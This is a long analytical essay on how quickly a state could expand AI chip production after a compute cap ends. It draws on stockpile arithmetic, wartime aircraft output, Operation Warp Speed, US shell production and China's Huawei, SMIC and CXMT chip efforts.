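A die stored for five years may still work perfectly but be much less powerful than new ones. According to figures in ChinaTalk, parts stored in 2020 for Nvidia's A100 would make a chip with an eighth of the computing power of the Blackwell B200, which Nvidia began shipping at the end of 2024. Per die, the A100 would have a quarter of the B200's power. The gap is a little smaller for the H100, released in 2022. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026 with the combined power of 23 million H100s, so a stored H100 would have about a quarter of the power of the average new chip.

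If new designs improve by a factor of *e* a year, a part stored for *t* years offers 1/*e*^*t* of the computing power of a new one. Nvidia's computing power per die grew about 1.5-fold a year from 2022 to 2025, while Dean's forecast used a factor of 1.35 for a fixed area of silicon.

| Time in storage | At 1.35 a year | At 1.5 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 41% | 30% |
| Five years | 22% | 13% |

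After five years, the 262,500 chips in the first example would match between 35,000 and 59,000 new chips with the same amount of silicon each. That is a large loss if rivals have kept building chips. Under a treaty that closed every AI chip plant, however, the newer designs might never have been manufactured, and the stored parts could be as good as anything in production.

The old chips would also still be powerful in absolute terms. An H100 can perform about 10^15 16-bit operations a second. If 262,500 of them ran together at 40% of that speed, they would take less than three hours to reach the MIRI draft's training-run limit of 10^24 operations.

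Huawei's stockpiled parts were better than some of its new ones. By ChinaTalk's figures, the 910C is equivalent to about 0.77 H100s and the newer Ascend 950 to about 0.5. The comparison is imperfect because the 950's rating uses FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format that the 910C doesn't natively support. Many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank its dies from about 665 mm² to about 400 mm² each because too many large dies made by SMIC would be defective. If a country loses access to foreign suppliers, its stockpiled chips may remain its best for some years.

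Stored parts can also become obsolete when newer chips can't use them. Even the smaller configuration of the 950DT, the version with HBM, needs four 24-gigabyte memory stacks. Most of Huawei's stored stacks hold only 16 gigabytes and are too slow. The company could use them only in more 910Cs, so it also needed 910C dies. A government would have to store matching sets of dies and memory and keep a packaging line that can still assemble the old chip.

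### Bridging a wait, or a peak and a fall

A stockpile bridges the wait for new capacity if it lasts until new parts arrive and those parts come in at a similar rate. If the 262,500 chips were finished at 50,000 a month from the end of the second month, the stock would run out a little over seven months after the cap ends. A converted country that kept its HBM equipment would get its first new chips after six to ten months, leaving little or no gap. A country that had to buy the equipment would wait more than a year.

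The next table compares four outcomes. "On time" means just as the stock runs out, and the late supply arrives after 13 months.

| | Chips in year 1 | Chips in year 2 | Ramp rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stock, fresh parts for 50,000 a month on time | 237,500 | 600,000 | 2.5 |
| Stock, fresh parts for 50,000 a month on time | 500,000 | 600,000 | 1.2 |
| Stock, fresh parts for 50,000 a month, but late | 262,500 | 550,000 | 2.1 |
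| Stock, fresh parts on time, but for only 10,000 a month | 310,000 | 120,000 | 0.4 |

The country in the second row does better than the one in the first, but its ramp rate is half as high. In the last row, an analyst who applied the commercial rate of 2.5 to the first year's output would forecast 775,000 chips for the second year, more than six times the correct number. It is safer to count the stockpile separately, add it once, and apply a growth rate only to output from fresh parts.

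A government facing the late supply could avoid the gap, and keep its packaging staff in practice, by packaging about 24,000 chips a month for 11 months. But the faster schedule would give it about 50% more computing work from the same chips by month 13, because they would have been running for longer. A government in a race would probably accept the fall in chip output.

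## What state money and compulsion can speed up

Once its stored parts run out, a government can get more chips only from working plants. Unlike AI companies after 2022, it can pay for plant and supplier capacity that may never earn a profit, guarantee to buy whatever a plant makes, take materials and production lines from other users, and order firms and workers to take part.

| Power | Delay in the commercial ramp that it would remove | Physical delay that it would leave |
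|---|---|---|
| Paying for capacity | Raising finance, and trying one process at a time | Up to 2 years to build a packaging plant, 2–4 years for a fab |
| Guaranteeing purchases | Waiting to see whether demand will last | The same construction, and 8 months or more for tools |
| Taking lines and materials | Outbidding other buyers, or waiting for their contracts to end | 6–10 months for the first AI chips from a converted line |
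| Directing firms and workers | Negotiating licences and recruiting staff | Training, installation and qualification |

Requisition would probably raise output first, because the production lines already exist. Long-term contracts tie up much of the world's logic and memory capacity, and CNAS notes that some of it is unavailable at any price. A government can override those contracts, but it gains capacity this way only once, and the amount depends on how much other products still use. In 2025 the four largest US chip designers used about 12% of advanced logic wafers, so taking all the rest would have multiplied their supply by about eight. AI already accounts for most DRAM demand, so taking the rest would less than double AI's supply.

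Paying for a plant and guaranteeing its sales solve different problems. With a guarantee, the chipmaker still has to raise the money, and the government may pay nothing if private customers buy the output. If the government pays for construction, it can build what no company would, such as two packaging plants that use rival methods in case one method fails.

A state that can direct firms can make a leading company teach its competitors. The American engine maker Pratt & Whitney did this by choice in the Second World War, licensing its designs mostly to car companies. Its rival Wright preferred to build its own branch plants. *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the US Army Air Forces, credits Pratt & Whitney and its licensees with about 394,000 engines, two-thirds of them from the licensees. Wright and its licensees made about 219,000. A government could order a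 chipmaker to share its packaging process, though the new producers would still need months to tune their production lines.

### Whether money was scarce

Another $100 billion of government money in 2026 would mostly have raised prices, because AI companies already had plenty of money and still could not get all the chips they wanted. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned almost $700 billion of capital spending that year, most of it for AI. According to CNAS, TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, had said in November 2025 that demand for the company's advanced production was about three times what it could supply.

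TSMC and the major memory makers, which build the chip plants, invested less in both 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even as orders for AI chips surged.

Chipmakers had good reasons to be cautious about expanding. During the pandemic-era shortage, customers double-booked orders to be sure of getting enough chips, and manufacturers that expanded to meet those orders ended up with idle plants and heavy losses. Booms and busts have cut the number of significant memory makers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in January 2026 that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and the company reserved capacity for steady customers such as Apple even at lower prices. State guarantees address the delay caused by this caution more directly than they address any other delay, because they move the risk of a collapse in demand from the chipmaker to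 the taxpayer.

A government guarantee to buy chips would take years to increase supply. Suppose a government had promised in early 2023 to buy every AI chip that TSMC and the memory makers could produce. Fabs begun then would have opened between 2025 and 2027, which might have prevented much of the 2026 shortage of logic and memory. The promise would have done little about the packaging shortage of 2023, when TSMC was waiting for tools it had already ordered.

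After a compute cap, a government might need to spend heavily just to match the commercial rate. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's AI investment was approaching $1 trillion a year, equal to about 3% of US GDP. AI companies that had spent years under a cap would probably have much smaller revenues, and investors would worry that governments might bring the cap back. Public money would then have to make up for the missing private investment before it could raise the total.

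### How big a national AI project could be

*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates what the US government could achieve by 2027 if it gathered the country's AI resources into one project. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US GDP in its peak year and the Apollo programme 0.8%. The same shares of GDP today would be about $122 billion and $244 billion. If 80% of the larger sum went to hardware, and a dollar bought 30% more computing power each year, three years of spending would pay for a 100-day training run of 1.2 × 10^29 operations.

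They also extrapolated Nvidia's sales to US companies, which gave 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, enough for about 3 × 10^29 operations in 100 days. Their headline figure is 2 × 10^29 operations, which is roughly 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and about two years ahead of the existing trend.

Very little of this acceleration comes from making more chips. The private trend already implied hardware spending of about $230 billion a year, so the project would mostly buy chips that companies would have bought anyway. Pooling them would give the largest project four or five times as much computing power, and Berg and Ho think this alone would move training runs forward by about a year. The estimate helps judge what a government could do with the chips its country has, but it does not justify assuming that chip production would grow faster. Berg and Ho also warn that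 a war over Taiwan could cut off the chip supply.

The five companies now plan to spend nearly three times the Apollo-scale budget in 2026. A government could still outspend them, and the United States put roughly 40% of its national output into the Second World War. But a government could not spend most of the extra money until more plants were built.

Electricity would be an easier problem for the state. Berg and Ho estimate that the 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts. They think the project could get this from gas plants already due to open in 2027, with help from the Defense Production Act, which lets the US government put its own orders ahead of everyone else's.

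### American military aircraft, 1940 to 1944

The best-known state-directed expansion is American aircraft production in the Second World War. The figures come from *The Production Record*, and the weights include spare parts.

| Year | Military aircraft | Ramp rate | Airframe weight (million pounds) | Ramp rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,086 | | 25 | |
| 1941 | 19,433 | 3.2 | 90 | 3.7 |
| 1942 | 47,836 | 2.5 | 315 | 3.5 |
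| 1943 | 85,898 | 1.8 | 759 | 2.4 |
| 1944 | 96,318 | 1.1 | 1,101 | 1.5 |

Over four years the number of aircraft doubled each year on average, while their total weight grew about 2.6-fold a year because later models were larger. The growth rate for weight is almost the same as the recent commercial growth rate for AI computing power, which also combines more units with better ones. The 1944 figures are low partly because military requirements were cut after March.

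The aircraft industry still missed its targets. President Roosevelt asked for 60,000 aircraft in 1942 and 125,000 in 1943, and manufacturers delivered 80% and 69% of those numbers.

Compulsion alone does not explain how fast American production grew, because the other warring governments used it too. From 1939 to 1944 the number of military aircraft produced grew by a factor of 2.1 a year in the United States, 1.4 in Germany and Japan, and 1.3 in Britain. The United States started with the lowest output of the four, had the world's largest car industry to draw on, and was out of reach of enemy bombers. British and French orders had also paid for some of its new factories before Roosevelt's programme began.

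Shortages moved from one input to another, much as they later did in AI chips. Machine tools were scarce until the end of 1942. The Martin company's plant at Omaha had only half its tools by the date they were all due. Aluminium was scarce too, and some manufacturers worsened the shortage by hoarding it. In January 1942 Robert Lovett, the War Department official responsible for air forces, protested that the Navy was still using aluminium for soda fountains and lockers.

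Priority ratings, which determined whose order a supplier filled first, had not solved the problem of metal shortages because officials could issue more high ratings than there was metal to satisfy. The Controlled Materials Plan, which began in the second quarter of 1943, instead allocated quantities of steel, copper and aluminium. After that summer, aluminium shortages held back aircraft production only in isolated cases, though new capacity and better ways of working the metal also helped. The government had taken almost three years to reach this point.

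Management was harder to allocate. The five leading airframe companies averaged 3,500 employees each at the end of 1938 and more than 100,000 five years later. According to one study of the period, the time needed to build up management was a principal limit on the expansion. The emergency sped up development, but not enormously. The main combat aircraft designed before 1939, excluding the unusually delayed B-17, took about four and a quarter years from first design to the 500th delivery, and those designed later took about three.

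Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan had one of the slowest starts, though the company had promised a B-24 bomber every hour. The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, a museum history, records 56 aircraft in all of 1942, 37 in January 1943 and 146 that April. The assembly line depended on a fixed design, but the government kept changing the B-24. Ford also had trouble adapting car-making methods to aircraft and needed more help from established aircraft makers than it expected.

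Willow Run did eventually reach high output. The Henry Ford counts 453 aircraft in April 1944, or one every 63 minutes, while History of War's *Liberator Production Pool* puts the peak at 428, in August. It also gives a total of 1,315 by the end of 1943, which implies a ramp rate of about 22 for that year. Critics were calling the plant "Will it Run" in 1943, so the ramp rate alone would give an analyst too favorable a view of how it was doing.

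The Air Forces handled design changes by keeping the production lines running on standard models and altering the finished aircraft at separate modification centres, which employed more than 45,000 people at their peak. Nobody can refit a finished chip this way. A government that rushed a faulty design into production would have to discard the chips, which gives it another reason to choose an old, proven design.

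### Covid-19 vaccines

Operation Warp Speed, the US vaccine programme of 2020, relied heavily on paying for factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work (WGCU, 2021). It also backed several vaccine technologies at once, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Companies could therefore prepare to manufacture before trial results were in, and they shipped their first doses within days of authorisation in December 2020.

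The programme still fell well behind its own schedule. Its scientific head, Moncef Slaoui, had promised "a few hundred million doses" by the end of 2020. A manufacturing consultant told WGCU that this was never possible. The official goal was 300 million doses by January 2021. Craven (2021), in *GAO*, reports that companies had released 63.7 million by the end of that month, about a fifth of the goal. Total deliveries passed 300 million around the end of April, three months late.

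Shortages of materials and trained staff caused some of the delay. FDAnews reports that one plant waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that normally shipped within a week, and that companies struggled to find staff with the right training. By December 2020 the government had used the Defense Production Act to give priority to 18 supply contracts. Such an order lets a vaccine maker get materials before other buyers, but it does not increase the total supply.

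Even three months late, the vaccines arrived very quickly for a new kind of product. But each dose contains only millionths of a gram of active ingredient, and the companies could adapt existing drug plants. A country with no working HBM line could not expect to reach hundreds of millions of units in half a year.

### Artillery shells since 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine, the US Army set out to raise production of 155 mm artillery shells from about 14,500 a month to 100,000. The Defense Post's *US Army Q4 Plan to Produce 100,000 Artillery Shells Delayed* gives the Army's intermediate targets.

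| Date | Monthly target | Reported monthly output |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | | 14,500 |
| 2023 | | 28,000 |
| October 2024 | 60,000 | about 40,000 |
| April 2025 | 75,000 | about 40,000 |
| October 2025 | 100,000 | |
| March 2026 | | 36,000 |

US Army production of 155mm shells doubled early and then stalled. The 2023 figure comes from Shephard Media's *US Army is close to producing 80,000 155mm shells per month*, whose title proved too optimistic. Minadeo (2025), in *Army's 155mm production rate stalls, 100,000 per month mark delayed till spring*, found that production was 40,000 a month in July 2025, the same as nearly a year before. By March 2026, output had grown by an average factor of only about 1.26 a year since the invasion, although the Army had spent $4.5 billion on production by September 2025, as Vandiver (2026) reports.

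The last figure in the table comes from the Pentagon's inspector general and is disputed. An Army official had told Congress in February that output was 56,000 a month, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The two may have been counting different things, but both figures are far below the target.

One plant forges the shell's steel body and another fills it with explosive. The inspector general called the metal parts "the limiting factor" (Army Times, 2026). The Army expects to be able to fill 140,000 shells a month by December 2027, but the inspector general estimates that it will have bodies for only 71,000 of them unless it can fix or replace a plant in Mesquite, Texas (Altman, 2026, *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*).

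General Dynamics was supposed to make 30,000 shell bodies a month at Mesquite, but by March 2026 it had made none that met the specification. The Army had let the company adapt machines built for an older shell because they were available and officials expected new machines to take longer. ProPublica, which interviewed 36 current and former employees and officials, found that the Army had never required a demonstration that the machines could make the newer shell. Nobody from the Army or General Dynamics had watched a full production line in operation.

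Former workers described robots that caught fire and presses that had to be hit regularly with a sledgehammer. General Dynamics missed eight deadlines, and in August 2025 the Army stopped work on two of the three lines. The plant has cost taxpayers $533 million. General Dynamics says ProPublica's account mischaracterises what happened but has not said which parts are wrong.

### What separated the fast expansions from the slow one

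Willow Run and Mesquite both began with a new plant, an unfamiliar process and a very confident contractor, but less depended on Willow Run. Other aircraft manufacturers were also learning new production methods, but there were many of them, and American aircraft output grew 2.5-fold in 1942 even though Willow Run finished only 56 aircraft. Warp Speed could likewise succeed even if some of its vaccines failed or arrived late. The Army relied on Mesquite for nearly a third of its shell production target, and in March 2026 it still had no plan for replacing those shells.

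Both fast programmes could also draw on a large working industry. Car companies made hundreds of thousands of aircraft engines, and drug companies already had plants and experienced staff. By contrast, General Dynamics was the only American producer of the steel shell bodies in 2022, and it made them mainly in a century-old plant in Scranton, Pennsylvania.

Compulsion seems to have mattered most in bringing in that wider industry. In 1940 and 1941, many small American manufacturers turned down aircraft work because civilian customers were less risky. After the country entered the war, the government cut civilian production so sharply that they had little choice but to take it. To get more shells for Ukraine, the Army offered money and waived contracting rules, but it did not order makers of cars or farm machinery to switch to forging steel for shells. Three cases are too few to show how much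 faster shell production would have grown if it had.

A country with working phone-chip and memory plants is in roughly the position of the United States in 1942, because it has experienced producers to convert. If it has to start HBM stacking at a single plant with untested machines, Mesquite is the better comparison, whatever the budget.

### What compulsion costs

Officials who allocate materials need good forecasts, and wartime planners often lacked them. By the end of 1943, aluminium was so plentiful in America that the government cancelled three new plants, and it cut production during 1944. But it had underestimated how much the B-29 bomber would need. By early 1945, some forms of aluminium were so scarce that the Air Forces released 1,000 soldiers to work in a Tennessee plant. Ford reached full production of the B-24 bomber only months before the government cut orders for it. A chip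 ministry could make the same kind of mistake by forcing up output of logic chips while memory remained short. Some of China's subsidised chip projects have produced nothing.

Targets also encourage people to neglect what the target leaves out. Aircraft manufacturers sometimes met their delivery schedules by putting off spare parts, and the Air Corps had ordered too few. In May 1941 one fighter group had 30% of its aircraft out of service for lack of parts. By that summer the Air Corps was using about a fifth of its new aircraft deliveries to supply parts for others. If a government judged its chip plants by the number of packages shipped, the plants might skimp on testing, and some of those chips would fail in the data centre.

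Managers may also hide bad news. In July 2024 General Dynamics' chief executive told investors that the first Mesquite line was "running and producing as we anticipated", but six former workers told ProPublica that it was producing no usable shells. In September 2024 the Army's acquisition chief said there had been "no major delays". In June 2025 the Army still expected to be only a few months late in reaching 100,000 shells a month, according to Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025). An analyst watching another country's chip programme should therefore give announced capacity much less weight than chips in use.

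Other industries would also suffer. Even without compulsion, AI demand helped to raise some DRAM prices by more than 600% in 2025, and CNAS cites forecasts that the PC and smartphone markets would shrink by 11% and 13% in 2026. Requisition could do much more damage. In 2021 carmakers lost an estimated $210 billion in revenue, partly because they could not finish vehicles without chips that cost a few dollars. Makers of chip tools and power equipment also need cheap chips, so shortages could hurt the expansion itself.

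A government in an emergency may reasonably accept most of these costs. The United States was willing to pay for vaccines it might have to throw away, because another month of the pandemic would have been far worse. A state that believes its survival depends on AI would be unlikely to be deterred by expensive phones or a few useless factories.

This reply is weaker when rushing causes delays. General Dynamics' former head of ammunition defended the Mesquite machines to ProPublica as "the fastest option available". Nearly four years after the first contract, the company is replacing most of them with conventional equipment like that in Scranton, and it hopes to start production in 2027.

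## Building without the world supply chain: China's AI chip programme

General Dynamics could order new machines when its first ones failed. A government that expands chip production after a compute cap may be unable to do the same if its suppliers are in countries that have imposed sanctions on it or want the same machines for themselves.

### What the commercial ramp took from abroad

The companies that expanded the commercial supply of AI chips bought most of their inputs from a handful of firms in a few friendly countries. The table lists these suppliers alongside the Chinese companies trying to replace them. The House Select Committee on the CCP names most of the tool and software firms, and Epoch AI names the packaging firms.

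| Input | Main suppliers | Chinese alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | SMEE, Yuliangsheng |
| Other chipmaking tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA (United States), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Naura, AMEC, SiCarrier |
| Photoresists | Japanese chemical companies | Small producers, mainly for older processes |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | CXMT, XMC |
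| Logic dies and packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC for dies; JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for packaging |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA (mostly American) | Empyrean, Primarius |

How soon a cut-off would reduce chip production depends on the input. A country that could no longer import memory would make fewer finished chips as soon as its stock ran out. Without imported photoresist, its fabs would stop within about a year. Losing access to new lithography machines would take longer to have an effect, because existing fabs would keep running. But the country couldn't add more fabs, and after a few years it might also run short of spare parts.

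Even a country on good terms with its suppliers would have to share their output with others. ASML makes only enough EUV machines each year for three or four large advanced fabs. During the commercial ramp, most of these machines went to a few companies that sold to customers almost everywhere. If a treaty collapsed, several governments might each want a complete supply chain at home, and they would be bidding for the same machines.

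Suppliers depend on their customers too. China has restricted exports of rare earth minerals and magnets during its trade dispute with the United States. Patel and colleagues report that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited these restrictions as the reason for letting Nvidia sell to China again. A state that controls a scarce material might be able to trade it for tools, at least for a while.

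### How China's government pays and pushes

China's chip programme since 2019 is the closest existing parallel to a state-directed expansion under this kind of pressure. In 2019 the Dutch government, working with the United States, kept EUV machines out of China. In 2020 the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC. Controls on AI chips and advanced chipmaking tools followed in 2022 and 2023, and controls on HBM at the end of 2024. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that the earlier measures shocked the Chinese government, which then made self-sufficiency a priority across the whole supply chain, not only in finished chips.

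The best-known source of money is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund", which buys shares in chip companies and has had three funding rounds.

| Round | Year | Size (yuan) | Approximate size (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2014 | 139 billion | 22 billion |
| Second | 2019 | 204 billion | 29 billion |
| Third | 2024 | 344 billion | 47 billion |

The third round put $2 billion into the memory maker CXMT, according to Patel and colleagues. All three rounds come to about $98 billion, to be spent over many years, while sales of chipmaking tools in China came to $136 billion from 2023 to 2025 alone. Most of the money must therefore come from other sources, including companies' own revenue, bank loans and local governments. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on tools in 2024, up from almost nothing two years earlier. SiCarrier, a toolmaker that Patel and colleagues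 describe as Huawei's creation, has raised another $2.8 billion.

The Communist Party and Huawei both direct the programme. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a 2023 reorganisation that created a party commission for science and technology. The commission's head, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, also leads the group that approves chip mergers and directs research money to bottlenecks. According to Chan, Huawei has taken the lead in coordinating the fabs and toolmakers.

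The government also pressures buyers. In 2025 it discouraged Chinese companies from buying the weakened chips that Nvidia designed for them, and told state-funded data centres to use domestic ones. Some local governments cut the electricity bills of data centres that run Chinese chips, which use more power for the same work. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* mentions pressure on domestic suppliers to cover up to 80% of Chinese demand. Domestic suppliers had 41% of the market in 2025, according to figures Chan cites from the research firm IDC, and Huawei had about half of that. Nvidia's share has fallen from at least 90% before 2023, though American export controls account for much of the fall.

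The pressure has limits. In 2026 the government let Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance buy Nvidia's H200, and the House committee cites reports that more than 400,000 of the chips could reach Chinese firms. Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association said that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better".

Pressure on buyers probably did not raise output in 2026, because Huawei could already sell everything it made. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September the company brought forward the training version of its next chip by three quarters while admitting that supply could not keep up with demand. A protected market is more useful to a company deciding whether to build its next plant, since it need not worry that Nvidia will win back its customers.

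### Local money and failed projects

Chinese cities compete to attract chip plants, and some have been fooled. Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC) was founded in 2017 and promised to invest 128 billion yuan (about $19 billion) in making 14-nanometre chips and then 7-nanometre ones. Its founders had no real experience of chipmaking. A district government in Wuhan put in the early money, while the private majority owner failed to pay its share.

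HSMC never produced a commercial chip, although it looked credible at first. It hired Chiang Shang-yi, who had run research at TSMC, as chief executive in 2019, and received an ASML lithography machine that December. Within weeks it had mortgaged the machine to a local bank. In July 2020 the district government admitted that the project was short of money. The local government took it over, and the company dismissed its remaining staff in early 2021.

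HSMC was not the only chip project to stall. Chinese state media counted six in five provinces within little more than a year, each with planned spending of at least 10 billion yuan. Tsinghua Unigroup, a much bigger state-backed company, defaulted on its debts in 2020, and a court later gave its former chairman a suspended death sentence for corruption. In 2022 investigators detained several managers linked to the Big Fund.

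But the same methods produced China's two main memory companies. The city of Hefei paid for most of CXMT's first plant. YMTC, which makes flash memory, began as part of Tsinghua Unigroup and survived its parent's collapse. Epoch AI notes that YMTC already uses hybrid bonding, a way of joining stacked dies that Huawei will need for its chips after 2030. A government that funds a dozen projects to get two good companies wastes a lot of money, but it still gets the companies. An outside analyst who had counted HSMC's planned capacity in 2019 would have been wrong, even though HSMC had a famous chief executive and an ASML machine to show visitors.

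### Huawei's output, 2023 to 2026

Huawei's Ascend chips make up most of China's AI chip output. By ChinaTalk's count, Huawei supplied about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents that Chinese companies have produced.

| Year | Chips (Patel and colleagues) | Chips (Epoch AI) | Ramp rate (Epoch AI) | H100-equivalents (Epoch AI) | Ramp rate | World ramp rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | | | | | | |
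| 2024 | 507,000 | 450,000 | | 180,000 | | |
| 2025 | 805,000 | 800,000 | 1.8 | 520,000 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 2026 | | 1.5 million (expected) | 1.9 | 880,000 | 1.7 | about 2.5 |

The world ramp rates are for H100-equivalents, and the 2026 rate is Epoch AI's average since 2024. The 2023 row is empty because there is no good estimate. Epoch AI's sales series for Huawei starts in 2024, and its January table lists 112,500 chips for each of the first three quarters of that year. The annual figure here assumes the same number for the fourth quarter, which fits ChinaTalk's total of 1.25 million chips for the two years.

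Nobody outside Huawei can say whether it made closer to 50,000 or 200,000 chips in 2023. Its output grew ninefold in 2024 if the lower figure is right, but only 2.3-fold if the higher one is.

The two sets of chip counts agree well, but they are not independent, because Epoch AI bases its Huawei figures on other analysts' estimates. Forecasts have tended to be too high. For example, CSIS projected about 1.9 million Ascend chips for 2024 and 2025 combined, roughly 50% more than Epoch AI's later figure.

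Huawei has grown faster than Nvidia in number of chips. Nvidia sold about 3.8 million chips in 2024 and 4.5 million in 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to sell 5.9 million in 2026, ramp rates of only 1.2 and 1.3. Huawei's computing power grew at about the world rate in 2025 but well below it in 2026. Over the two years, it grew by a factor of about 2.2 a year, against 2.6 for the world.

Most of the growth in 2025 came from Huawei's move from the 910B to the two-die 910C. The number of dies it used rose from about 500,000 to 1.4 million, nearly as fast as its computing power. In 2026 Huawei switched half of its production to the Ascend 950PR, which has smaller dies, and the gain per chip disappeared.

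These figures also overstate how much China could manufacture itself. Huawei had stockpiled enough TSMC dies to cover its whole output in 2024 and 2025, and nearly all the memory came from South Korea. The growth rate for those years therefore mostly measures how fast Huawei and its partners could package foreign parts.

By 2026 much more of the production was Chinese. Of the 880,000 H100-equivalents, about 370,000 depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM. About 380,000 come from the 950PR, which uses slower Chinese memory, and only about 120,000 come from chips with Chinese HBM. Domestic HBM had supported almost no AI chips the year before, so any growth factor for that last group would be enormous and useless for forecasting.

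Even these numbers may overstate what Chinese developers get from the chips. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips with Huawei engineers on site, could not complete a training run, and went back to Nvidia. But other Chinese companies also make AI chips. Cambricon had sold about 170,000 in total by ChinaTalk's count, and Chan cites a plan to deliver 500,000 in 2026.

### SMIC has spare dies and CXMT lacks memory

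Chan told the House committee that China's main near-term bottleneck was advanced logic fabrication. Epoch AI and Patel et al. think it is memory. A government would spend its next $10 billion on logic fabs if it agreed with Chan, but on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) if it agreed with the others.

Estimates of SMIC's capacity differ widely. Patel and colleagues put its advanced capacity (7-nanometre chips and better) at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. Chan cites a Nikkei report that China as a whole planned to go from 20,000 advanced wafers a year to 100,000 within one to two years.

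The yearly unit in Chan's testimony is almost certainly a mistake. Huawei's phone processor has a 137 mm² die, and about 460 of these fit on a 300 mm wafer. If every die worked, 20,000 wafers a year would yield about 9 million phone chips, but Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year. Even if the figure is monthly, it is less than half of Patel and colleagues' estimate. They may have counted installed capacity, while Nikkei may have counted the wafers that fabs were producing.

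SMIC's yields are poor, mainly because it has no EUV machines. It prints each fine layer in several passes with older DUV machines, and every extra pass adds cost and another chance of error. The *Financial Times* reported in early 2025 that close to 40% of Huawei's latest AI chips worked, up from about 20% a year before.

Huawei has adapted its designs to this by using smaller dies. If 70% of the small phone dies work, as Epoch AI assumes for illustration, the defect formula used earlier implies that only about 18% of the 910C's 665 mm² dies would work, and 35% of the 950's 400 mm² dies. A wafer would then give about 14 working 910C dies, enough for 7 chips, or 50 working 950 dies, enough for 25. Each 950 is weaker than a 910C, but Huawei would still get more than twice as much computing power from a wafer.

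At those yields, and with 20% losses in packaging, the roughly 1.07 million 950-family chips that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would need about 4,500 wafers a month. That is a tenth of the capacity Patel and colleagues estimate and less than a quarter of the lower figure. SMIC could meet this demand even though it also makes phone chips and processors for Huawei's competitors. Patel and colleagues also expected SMIC to make more Ascend dies in 2025 than Huawei had memory for. Chan's view of the bottleneck is hard to reconcile with these estimates, although it could become correct once memory is plentiful.

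The memory shortage is easier to see in the forecasts from Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, some of which Epoch AI uses in its own model.

| Year | SMIC advanced wafers a month | Ramp rate | CXMT wafers a month for HBM | Ramp rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45,000 | | 5,000 | |
| 2026 | 60,000 | 1.3 | 30,000 | 6.0 |
| 2027 | 80,000 | 1.3 | 55,000 | 1.8 |
| 2028 | | | 100,000 | 1.8 |

SMIC's growth rate is lower than TSMC's. TSMC's output of 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre wafers grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year from early 2024 to late 2025, starting from a base several times as large as SMIC's. CXMT's sixfold growth in 2026 is typical of an industry that has barely begun.

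The CXMT column gives figures for the end of each year, and Epoch AI allows five months to turn a started wafer into a finished AI chip. Chips finished in 2026 therefore use wafers started from roughly August 2025 to July 2026, when CXMT was processing far fewer than 30,000 a month. Epoch AI says that adjusting for the year-end figures and the five-month delay cuts its 2026 estimate by a factor of four.

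Chinese HBM production has been slow to appear. Patel and colleagues predicted that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM would require about a million stacks, before losses, from CXMT and the smaller XMC. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that CXMT has begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the type used in Nvidia's Blackwell. In October, *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) put CXMT's yield at 20–30%.

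An ordinary memory company would probably lose money at that yield, because Samsung or SK Hynix could undercut it. CXMT's customers can't legally buy from either company and were paying several times the foreign price for smuggled stacks. So the export controls that keep CXMT from getting some tools also let it start selling before its process is ready. If it raised its yield from 25% to 50%, it would double its output without new machines.

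Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output would grow by a factor of 2.9 a year, from about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 to about a million in 2028. Nvidia's output would grow by a factor of about 2.1 a year, but it would be close to 100 million in 2028, so Huawei would go from about 0.5% of Nvidia's output to about 1%.

### Will China catch up?

David Manheim, a researcher who writes about AI risk, argued in an online debate in 2025 that Chinese state investment would gradually overcome the barriers over a decade or more. Manheim accepted that the next few years were largely fixed, because the fabs that will open by 2029 are already under construction. After that, Manheim argued, a government facing an embargo would have strong reason to keep paying and could wait longer for results than most companies can, so Chinese production could far exceed that of the West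 by the mid-2030s. Manheim acknowledged that a command economy might invest in the wrong technology and be slow to notice.

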